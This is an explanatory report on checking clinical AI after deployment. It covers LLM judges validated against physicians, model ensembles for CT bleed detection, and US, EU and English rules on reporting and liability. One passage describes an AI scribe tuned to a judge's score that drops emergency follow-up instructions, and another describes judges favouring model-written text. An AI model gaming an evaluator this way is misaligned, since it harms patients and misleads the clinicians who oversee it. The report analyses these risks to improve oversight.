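To calibrate a judge, clinicians label a set of outputs without seeing the judge's grades. The team adjusts the judge on some cases, freezes its settings and tests it on others. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at the Mayo Clinic for an AI assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. The team refined the judge on 132 invented questions, then tested it on 1,285 real exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians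 labelled each exchange independently and resolved their disagreements, with a third physician's help if necessary.

| | Physicians: wrong answer | Physicians: right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged it | 322 | 50 | 372 |
| Judge passed it | 35 | 878 | 913 |
| Total | 357 | 928 | 1,285 |

The judge caught 322 of the 357 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 90.2%. (The paper calls this figure specificity, because it treats a right answer as the positive result.) The judge also flagged 50 of the 928 right answers, or 5.4%. If a physician needs five minutes per exchange, reading all 1,285 takes 107 hours and reading only the flagged ones takes 31. Reading a random 100 of the answers the judge passed would add about eight hours and should turn up about four wrong answers.

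Flags are less reliable when errors are rare. The physicians judged 28% of the assistant's answers wrong, counting incomplete answers as wrong. Suppose a judge with the same sensitivity and false-flag rate reads 5,000 scribe notes a week, of which 50 contain a serious error. It would flag 45 of those 50 and 267 sound notes, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Reviewing the flagged notes would take 26 hours a week, compared with 417 hours for all the notes.

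As with human reviewers, the raw agreement rate is misleading when errors are rare. Collaco and colleagues report that the Mayo judge and the physicians agreed on whether an answer was right in 93.4% of exchanges. But in the example of 5,000 notes, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with clinicians on 99% of them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of pediatric decision-support software in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

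The Mayo result is encouraging because the patients and questions were real. However, the judge graded past exchanges and had no effect on care. The judge and the assistant both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make the same mistakes. Any shared mistakes that the physicians noticed are already counted in the 35 misses, but other kinds of question could expose more. Half of the 50 false flags were for answers that the judge marked as incomplete or too vague, so some of them may reflect a stricter standard rather than a mistake.

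### What judges miss

Results from other hospitals and tasks vary widely. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, as judges of four sets of German text from routine documentation at a university hospital. In letters to cancer patients, the judges caught between 13% and 90% of clinical errors, depending mainly on the model. The judge that caught 90% also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, probably because it raised many false alarms, so a hospital that chose its judge by agreement alone would have rejected it.

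The same judges did worse when they had to choose the better of two discharge summaries. They reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries. All of them tended to prefer text written by a model to text written by a person. A hospital that uses a judge to compare the scribe's notes with its clinicians' notes may therefore get a result biased towards the scribe.

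Models have done better at reviewing summaries of patients' records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, by Croxford and colleagues, describes a model that scores these summaries on a published quality scale. Collaco and colleagues report that its best version reached an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human raters, where 1 would mean identical scores. Pakull and colleagues cite a checker for single statements in a summary of a hospital stay, which agreed with clinicians 93.2% of the time, more often than any two of the clinicians agreed with each other.

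Omissions are much harder for model judges to catch, because the note contains no text to mark as wrong. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a model judge and an eye specialist rated 640 AI answers to questions about eye problems. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. Two human raters reached 0.572 on completeness, so part of the difficulty is that completeness is hard for anyone to rate consistently.

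*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one deliberate error. Eight LLM judge designs scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the range was only 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. Asking more often or rewording the question helped little.

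Changing the task helped more. One method lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note, so the model answers a series of yes-or-no questions instead of searching for what is missing. It detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that does everything in one request detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions, still missing almost two-thirds, and falsely flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

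The consultations came from actors and scripts, and the lead author works for Composo, a company that runs its own judge. But the finding also reflects poorly on that judge, so bias in its favour is less of a worry. Human reviewers are not a reliable standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, whether omissions or false statements.

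None of these studies followed a hospital that relied on a judge in daily operation. The Mayo and German studies come closest because they used real hospital material, but both applied the judges afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests running a judge in shadow mode on live cases first.

### Several models reading one scan

For images, a hospital can compare the AI's answer with those of other models trained for the same task. Fang, Johnston and colleagues tested this method at Stanford on software that detects bleeding inside the skull (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025). They trained five models on 18,370 head CT scans from a public collection. Each model reads the same scan as the commercial AI and answers yes or no, and the share that agrees with the AI indicates how much confidence to place in its answer. The method needs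 no access to the vendor's model, and no radiologist has to label the scan first.

When the AI reports a bleed, agreement from two or fewer of the five models counts as low confidence. When the AI reports no bleed, all five have to disagree. The radiologist can then read a low-confidence scan without relying on the AI. The test used 2,919 scans, 45% of them with a bleed:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
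|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The AI was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one of the five other models disagreed with it, compared with 9% of those where all five agreed. But on 138 scans, a radiologist would have seen high confidence beside a wrong answer. The paper's counts add up only if its "positive" and "negative" labels refer to the AI's answers, in which case 117 of the 138 were bleeds that all six models missed. Most of the unanimous errors involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed.

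The figure of 454 other errors also overstates how many the warning would catch, because disagreement from one model is not enough to trigger it. The benefit also depends on how common bleeds are. Where 5% of scans show a bleed, correcting the low-confidence scans would improve the accuracy of the AI's positive answers by 38%, with false alarms on 0.14%. For its negative answers, the gain would be 0.41% and the false alarms 1.4%. A department might still accept that trade-off, because a missed bleed can be far worse than an unnecessary second look. These gains assume that radiologists correct every error the warning flags, which is optimistic given the evidence on automation bias.

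In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, the Stanford group adds that performance differed by patients' sex, age and race. A hospital would also need labelled scans to train the five models for each new task. The researchers suggest that a change in agreement over several weeks could signal drift, but did not test this.

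### Judges in the live pathway

A judge model that only reports scores does not affect patients' care. Abou Mrad and colleagues argued in November 2026 that it becomes part of the intervention once the hospital uses its scores to decide which notes a clinician reviews, which draft goes out or which version of the scribe to keep. The hospital then has to evaluate the judge's effect on care as well as its accuracy.

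An AI scribe might leave out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions, the model judging the note may pass it. If the vendor then tries 20 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, that prompt may produce shorter, tidier notes that omit such instructions more often, raising the score while making the notes worse. Training the scribe on the judge's grades could have the same effect.

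In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. Correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want a separate test of any version that a judge helped to choose, using cases that nobody used in development and assessors who can't see the judge's scores.

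They also advise hospitals to review random samples of both the outputs a live judge accepts and those it rejects. For example, a judge might block draft replies to patients that it classifies as unsafe. Reviewers who read only the accepted replies can find unsafe ones that got through, but they will miss any correct and urgent reply that the judge blocked. Reviewers should again work blind, this time without seeing the judge's verdict.

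The argument is logically sound, but the article is a perspective and describes its requirements as proposals that still need testing. Nineteen of its 66 references are preprints, and one author co-founded a company that builds infrastructure for clinical AI. Sampling rejected outputs is among the cheaper proposals, and a hospital could adopt it without waiting for better evidence.

### Who checks the judge

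The main objection to model judges is that someone has to be responsible for another system. A judge has its own version, instructions and error rate, and its vendor can update the underlying model without changing the product's name. If the measured error rate in the scribe's notes then rises, the cause could be the scribe, the judge or the patients. To check the judge, the person responsible can have it regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. Since the notes are the same, different grades mean the judge has changed. But the set becomes dated, like the golden set in AEGIS, so clinicians also have to label new notes.

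Adding a second judge doesn't remove the need for clinicians. In the evaluation of children's decision support, judges agreed with one another more than with physicians, and panels of several models matched physicians no better than the best single judge. The unanimous errors in the Stanford test show the same weakness in image-reading models. Abou Mrad and colleagues also cite a review in which 13 of 49 healthcare studies that used judges had no validation by human experts.

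Supporters can reply that a judge only has to direct reviewers' time better than chance. In the example of 5,000 notes, reviewers spent 26 hours on 312 flagged notes and found 45 serious errors. If they had read 312 random notes instead, they would have found about three. Even a weak judge would beat chance. Suppose the 50 errors were all omissions and the judge performed like the better method in the test by Fox and colleagues. It would flag about 325 notes containing 18 of the 50 errors, while 325 random notes would contain about three.

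This is a good reason to use judges to find errors, but not a reason to trust the notes they pass. The weak judge would miss 32 of the 50 omissions, and clinicians might read the notes it passed less carefully because they appear to have been checked. Estimating how many errors remain requires reviewing a random sample that includes passed notes. Someone also has to spend 26 hours a week reading the flagged notes. If a hospital buys a judge without assigning anyone this work, the flags add to the production data that nobody is responsible for reviewing.

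## What law requires of vendors, hospitals and clinicians

The law could settle who has to read a judge's flags, and in a few places it assigns part of that work. But many duties apply only if the software counts as a medical device, and a report to a regulator is usually due only after an injury or a fault that could cause one. In December 2026 the position is roughly this:

| Party | Monitor performance | Keep logs | Report incidents | Review each output |
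|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vendor | For devices, investigate complaints; more only if the regulator demands it | Device complaint files; security logs | For devices, deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days | No |
| US hospital | General quality programme; reasonable efforts against discrimination | Security logs | For devices, deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | Indirectly, because the responsible person must authenticate each chart entry |
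| US clinician | No | No | No federal duty | Ordinary standard of care; an explicit duty in Texas |
| EU vendor | For devices, a surveillance plan; AI Act monitoring from August 2028 | AI Act logs for at least six months, from August 2028 | For devices, serious incidents within 15 days at most, and harmful trends | No, but the design must allow human oversight from August 2028 |
| EU hospital | From August 2028, following the vendor's instructions | From August 2028, at least six months for logs it controls | National device rules; AI Act notices from August 2028 | From August 2028, it must assign competent overseers |
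| EU clinician | No | No | National rules | National malpractice law |
| English vendor | Safety case and hazard log; surveillance plan for devices | Safety and device records | For devices, serious incidents within 15 days at most, and harmful trends | No |
| English hospital | Its own safety case and hazard log | Safety records, with no set period for AI outputs | NHS safety reporting; device reports to the regulator are mostly voluntary | No specific rule |
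| English clinician | No | No | Professional duty to raise concerns | Ordinary duty of care |

"No" in the table means that no general statute or regulation imposes the duty, though a contract or employer may. The AI Act entries cover only systems the act classes as high-risk. Device vendors have the most detailed duties but rarely see what happens to patients. Hospitals can see those outcomes, but none of their duties in the table expressly requires anyone to sample outputs and measure an error rate.

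### Which software counts as a device in the United States

A 2016 statute takes some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on that exclusion from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, it replaced a 2022 version. To escape, software has to meet four conditions:

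1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or a signal.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that flags bleeding on a CT scan fails the first condition, so it is a device. The FDA had authorised more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

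Risk scores are harder to classify. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) advises companies that software is probably not regulated as a device if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning. It advises them to expect oversight of software that issues time-critical directives or obscures its logic. By that summary, a sepsis alert seems to count as a device. The FDA authorised its first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, after hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis model.

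Vendors generally treat an AI scribe as documentation software that the FDA does not regulate. A scribe that also suggests a diagnosis or a drug would have to meet the four conditions.

The FDA's 2026 guidance loosened one point: the agency will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other conditions, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). Gonzalez and Newberger say in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that it is unusual for the agency to make such changes without asking for public comment, and that the guidance never specifically mentions AI. Covington says in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the guidance is not a fundamental deregulation, because most existing policies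 remain.

The fourth condition in effect lets case review replace regulation. A vendor can meet it by showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation, whether or not they look at it. Software can therefore be exempt from device surveillance because clinicians are able to check its advice, even though the experiments on automation bias found that doctors often follow wrong advice they could have checked.

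### Who reports to the FDA

Manufacturers and hospitals have different duties to report problems with medical devices. A manufacturer must tell the FDA when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report, but only five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

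Hospitals must report device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. They must report serious injuries within the same period to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Reporting malfunctions is voluntary. Doctors' offices are exempt from these requirements.

Suppose a hospital audits its CT software and finds that it misses twice the share of bleeds it used to, but that radiologists caught every one it missed. Because no patient was injured, the law doesn't require the hospital to tell anyone. The manufacturer might have to report the finding as a malfunction, but only if it learns of it. If the tool is instead an AI scribe that falls outside the legal definition of a device, these rules don't require anyone to file a report, even after a death.

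Other federal rules cover parts of the gap. To take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, a hospital must run an ongoing, data-driven quality programme, and whoever is responsible for an entry in a patient's chart must authenticate it. A hospital could review its AI outputs under the quality programme, but the rule doesn't mention AI. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals and vendors to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient information. These logs help show who opened a record, but they don't have to preserve an AI scribe's original draft.

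### The federal rules on health record software

Under another set of federal rules, hospitals receive information about some predictive models until the end of 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which was called ASTP/ONC when it ran the hospital survey analysis described earlier, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

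In 2024 a rule called HTI-1 added requirements for predictive tools. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the rule's "model card", in which a developer states a tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and take part in real-world testing of their certified software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the disclosure duty covered only tools that the record developer had created. About two-thirds of hospitals with predictive AI had some from other companies, so the duty left out many of the models in use.

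Most of these requirements are about to end. ONC published the final version of a deregulatory rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the decision-support criterion will no longer include the model-card information, users' access to it or the duty to manage risks. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) dates this change to 28 December 2026. Developers will also stop submitting real-world testing plans and will report results only for certain data connections.

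The rest of the rule is narrower than ONC's proposal, which drew more than 6,400 comments. ONC proposed removing 34 of 60 certification criteria but removed 14. It kept its proposal on model cards, however. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to leave the decision-support criterion unchanged. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) also reports objections from hospitals and clinicians that the work of vetting AI would shift to them.

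ONC replied that, according to developers, most clinical users didn't engage with the information. That may well be true, since a doctor seeing patients has little reason to open a description of training data. The argument applies less well to hospital committees and analysts, who could use the information to choose a baseline or to ask why local results differ from the vendor's.

The loss of these requirements also has a limited effect on review after go-live, because a model card, like other developer documentation, can't show how a tool performs in a particular hospital. The risk-management duty and yearly review were closer to monitoring, but they applied to the developer and did not give the hospital a reviewer. The remaining requirement in the certification rules is that users be able to send feedback on rule-based prompts, such as a fixed reminder for a blood test. It doesn't cover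 predictive models, such as a sepsis score.

Hospitals that want the old disclosures will have to require them by contract. Legal 500 doesn't expect developers to cut prices in return, because ONC's analysis assumes they will invest their savings rather than pass them on. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it's unclear whether the rule will include new transparency requirements.

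### The duty not to discriminate

Hospitals must still try to prevent discrimination through the tools they use, a duty the model cards were meant to help them meet. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a hospital has "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

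McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains that the definition of a tool covers anything, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, but excludes tools for scheduling, staffing or automated medical coding. McDermott also points out that a hospital has its own duty to comply, whatever the developer's liability, and its policies should document the steps it takes. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the office's disclosure rules as a source of information for meeting this duty. The disclosures will stop being compulsory on 28 December, but the duty will remain.

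This rule is the closest US federal law comes to requiring hospitals to monitor AI after they start using it, but it has two large gaps. It requires "reasonable efforts" without setting a sample size, deadline or measure. The duty to search also depends on a tool's inputs rather than its results. The algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by using health costs as a stand-in for medical need did not use race as an input, so a hospital could have checked such a tool's inputs and had no reason under the rule to look further.

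The same is probably true of an AI scribe that makes more errors for patients with a particular accent. A recording isn't a variable that measures national origin, and a scribe that only writes notes may not count as supporting clinical decisions under the rule. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but it doesn't require a hospital to compare error rates between groups.

HHS's *Informs Covered Entities of Partial Vacatur of 2024 ACA Nondiscrimination Final Rule* (2026) explains that a federal court struck out the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025. The court left the provisions on decision-support tools in place.

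In July 2026 HHS, the US health department, ended liability for unintended unequal effects under Title VI, the older civil-rights law on race, colour and national origin. It will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when investigating intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies partly on Title VI's enforcement mechanisms, so the department may be reluctant to pursue a hospital over unequal error rates alone. A hospital that discovers such a gap between groups and ignores it faces a greater legal risk, because an investigator could treat the decision not to act as evidence of intent.

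### State laws that depend on clinician review

Some states regulate clinicians' use of AI directly. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations if they review all records created with it. The review must meet the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, and practitioners must tell patients about the AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000.

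California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information to carry a notice that AI produced them, with instructions for reaching a person. The clinic can leave the notice out if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message.

Both laws give case review legal consequences, but neither defines how careful the review must be. Under the Texas law, a clinician who leaves a note unedited hasn't necessarily committed a breach, and edits don't prove that the clinician really checked the note. California's exemption gives clinics a reason to route drafts through a clinician, but also to count a quick click as a review. A clinic could support its claim to the exemption by storing reading times and comparing a sample of sent messages with the patients' charts, but neither law requires that.

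Neither law makes anyone responsible for monitoring the outputs over time, so every doctor in Texas could comply without anyone noticing that an update had made the drafts worse.

### The European Union

EU law comes closer to requiring aggregate review, but much of it isn't yet in force. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to track a device's performance after sale, which is called post-market surveillance. They must have a plan for actively collecting data throughout the device's life, and must use the results to update their assessment of its benefits and risks. They must also report serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a serious threat to public health.

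The AI Act adds duties for "providers", who are usually vendors, and "deployers", who are usually hospitals. The main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets that test, so an image-reading tool or a sepsis model would normally count as high-risk. An AI scribe that only writes notes probably would not.

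The vendor of a high-risk system must monitor how the system performs after sale and design it to record events automatically. The design must also let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias and override an output. The deployer must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system's operation, and suspend it and notify the vendor and authorities if it appears dangerous. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

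The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to the definition of a named owner, but a hospital could name the radiologists who use a tool as its overseers. Each would then check individual scans, and no one would examine the results as a whole.

The monitoring duty is similarly weak because it depends on the vendor's instructions for use. A vendor might ask the hospital to compare 200 results a month with radiologists' reports, but if it only asks users to report faults, the hospital can arguably comply by waiting for complaints. A hospital that keeps six months of logs but audits once a year could also have lost half of the evidence by the time of the audit.

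These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk deadline to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients.

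Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using a tool in 2029 that is exempt from most of the act. Yang and colleagues note that it is unclear in practice what counts as a material change, and who has to oversee a system that its vendor updates continuously.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed further relief for the device sector. It would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply directly. Most duties would then come from device law, which places far more of them on manufacturers than on hospitals.

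### England

England has its own pair of safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device or uses AI. DCB0129 applies to the vendor and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both must keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how they control it, and a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

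Each also needs a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who approves these documents. For an AI scribe, the hospital's officer might list "wrong drug name in a signed note" as a hazard and clinicians' review as the control. When an update or an incident changes the risk, the officer has to revise the log and decide whether the safety case is still valid.

The standards give an officer a formal role after go-live, which US law does not. But they don't set how many outputs the officer should sample or how much time the work should get, and one officer may cover every software system in a hospital. If the hazard log relies on clinicians to catch errors and nobody measures how many they catch, the paperwork can be in order even while clinicians are missing errors. The standards entitle the officer to ask for that measurement, and a good officer would do so.

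Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers selling in Great Britain have had to follow stricter surveillance rules from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), with reporting deadlines much like the EU's. NHS England advises that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. The same product could therefore be subject to surveillance in Great Britain but not in the United States.

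Hospitals and their staff can report device problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, and NHS organisations record safety incidents in a national system. As in the US, someone first has to recognise that the software played a part.

The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on new rules. In a call for evidence that closed in February 2026, the commission asked how to monitor AI after deployment and how to divide responsibility between manufacturers, healthcare organisations and individual professionals. Its recommendations, planned for 2026, can't give a hospital a new duty unless the government or a regulator acts on them.

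### What incident databases contain

MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports, would show which AI tools are failing if reporting worked well. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched for reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices and found 943. More than 98% of them concerned fewer than five products, and the other 800-plus devices had fewer than 20 reports in total.

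These devices very likely made more mistakes than the count shows. The rest probably went unreported because nobody connected them with the software, or because they caused no injury that anyone had to report. The count also can't give an error rate, because the database doesn't record how often hospitals used each device.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 of these reports. About a quarter (108) described a problem that might have involved the AI, and another 148 didn't contain enough information to tell.

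Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, classified 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 on devices that use machine learning:

| Finding | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Hazard that could have harmed a patient | 66% |
| Actual harm | 16% |
| Problem with the data going into the device | 82% |
| Problem with how people used the device | 7% |

Problems of use made up only 7% of the reports but were about four times as likely as other problems to involve harm. Automation bias would belong in that group, and it may be underreported. A doctor who wrongly trusted the software may not know it or may not want to write it down, whereas a poor image is visible to the person who took it.

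Other databases add little. The Veterans Affairs safety reports had no category for AI. The EU made the first parts of its device database, Eudamed, compulsory in May 2026, but not the part for incident reports.

### Why gradual decline rarely becomes a report

Suppose a hospital scans 200 patients with bleeds a year, and its software for finding bleeds misses 5% of them when installed and 10% three years later. The software's misses rise from 10 a year to 20. Radiologists catch most of these, and perhaps two patients a year are harmed.

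Each of the two cases looks like an ordinary miss of the kind the vendor's manual warns about. If 100 hospitals have the same problem, about 200 patients a year are harmed, but each hospital sees only two of them. An incident report is required only if someone suspects the software, and the radiologist who signed the radiology report is a more obvious person to blame.

Under FDA rules, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, including the claims on its label, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. If the label claims 95% sensitivity, one missed bleed doesn't contradict it. Only a measurement over many scans can show that sensitivity has fallen to 90%. The manufacturer's duty to report this kind of malfunction therefore depends on aggregate review, which US law generally doesn't require.

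European device law partly addresses the problem through trend reporting. A manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. The manufacturer must state in advance what rate it expects and how it will detect a rise. Great Britain's 2025 rules include a similar duty. Trend reporting is a form of aggregate review and could in principle catch the doubled rate of missed bleeds. But the manufacturer can count only the incidents hospitals report, so it won't detect the rise if radiologists correct the misses without reporting them.

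Yang and colleagues propose that regulators set minimum standards for detecting drift, with results broken down by patient group and a required response when performance falls by a clinically meaningful amount. These standards would require measurement without waiting for an injury. Someone would still have to decide how large a drop is clinically meaningful, and a small hospital might see too few cases to detect one.

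### Who pays when a patient is harmed

Regulation is meant to prevent errors, while liability law determines who pays for them. In the US, an injured patient can bring three main kinds of claim, and may bring all of them over the same error.

A malpractice claim against a clinician depends on whether they acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines eight combinations of AI advice and physician response. In this analysis, a doctor is likely to be liable in only two of them: rejecting a correct recommendation of standard care, and following an incorrect recommendation to depart from it. The legally safest course is therefore to give standard care whatever the software recommends. This protects patients from strange advice but also discourages doctors from following a tool's advice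 when it is right and the usual practice is wrong.

Malpractice law applies easily to an AI scribe's errors. A clinician who signs a note is legally responsible for a wrong dose in it, even if the software invented the dose. A court will probably ask whether the clinician should have noticed the dose, which he or she could have checked. Critics have a point when they call this arrangement unfair, since a clinician can't know when a vendor has changed the model.

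Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of staff they employ, and they can also be negligent themselves. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital that had failed to oversee the treatment of a young man's broken leg, which surgeons later had to amputate. By analogy, a patient could argue that a hospital was negligent to install a sepsis model and never check whether it worked. That argument is weaker if few other hospitals monitor their models, because the hospital can reply that it followed common practice, although courts don't always accept that defence.

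A product liability claim against the vendor requires showing a defect, and US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The vendor can also argue that the clinician should have caught the error before it affected the patient. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the family blamed the design of the screen staff used to order oxygen monitoring. A lower court dismissed the claim against the software's maker, but a federal appeals court revived it. The decision concerned ordinary software rather than AI and did not establish that the design was defective, but it shows that a clinician's involvement doesn't automatically protect the vendor.

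Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed more than 800 court cases about software and found 51 that involved physical injury, most of them about conventional programs. Predictions about liability for AI therefore rest largely on analogy. Patients may also struggle to prove a case, because they need to show which version of the software produced the output and how a better design would have changed it.

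In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, over its claims that the software had a very low rate of invented content. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. A vendor can face legal risk if it publishes an error rate that nobody can reproduce.

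The EU has gone further on product liability, with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of negligence, including defects that arise from their later updates. This suits AI better than a rule that covers only defects present on the day of sale. The directive doesn't cover negligence by hospitals, which stays under national law.

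In England, a national scheme run by NHS Resolution normally pays claims against NHS hospitals, so individual doctors seldom pay damages. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products, but it is uncertain whether the act covers software supplied on its own.

### How contracts move the cost

A vendor and a hospital may not end up paying the shares of damages that a court assigns them, because their contract can require one to reimburse the other. In an indemnity clause, one side promises to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Vendors often ask hospitals to indemnify them for anything that arises from clinical use, and cap what they owe the hospital at about a year's fees.

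Suppose a court awards a patient $2 million and finds the vendor 60% responsible and the hospital 40%. Without an indemnity clause in their contract, the vendor pays $1.2 million and the hospital $800,000. If the hospital has promised to indemnify the vendor for clinical use, it may have to pay the whole $2 million. If the vendor has instead promised to cover losses from faults in its software, up to a cap of $300,000, a hospital that has to pay the full award first could recover only that much of the vendor's $1.2 million share.

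When a hospital agrees to indemnify an AI vendor, patients can still sue the vendor because they aren't party to the contract. But the vendor has less financial reason to look for errors, since the hospital pays for them. The hospital has more reason to look, but may not have the access it needs unless it has also negotiated for logs and version labels. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their bargaining power to get better terms, which is realistic for a large health system but much less so for a small rural hospital that takes a vendor's standard contract.

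A sensible clause would divide the cost of errors according to what each side controls. For example, the vendor could pay for errors caused by an update it didn't announce, and the hospital could pay for those caused by ignoring a warning. To apply the clause, both sides would need records of which version ran and what each side knew.

### Whether monitoring raises or lowers the risk

Hospital lawyers can reasonably worry that a review creates evidence. If an audit finds serious errors in 2% of notes, the hospital does nothing, and a patient is later hurt, the audit shows that the hospital knew about the errors. Without the audit, the patient's lawyer would have to prove that the hospital should have known. In England, an audit that reveals serious harm to a particular patient may also trigger the statutory duty of candour, which requires the hospital to tell the patient and apologise.

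US law offers hospitals some protection when they investigate and correct safety problems. A 2005 federal statute makes certain safety analyses confidential if a hospital prepares them for a patient safety organisation, a listed body that collects such reports, and many states protect internal peer review. These protections cover the analysis but not the underlying medical records, and they may not cover material that the hospital has to keep for another legal purpose. Under federal evidence rules, a patient's lawyer also can't use a later corrective step, such as withdrawing a faulty model, to prove negligence, although it may be admissible on other questions.

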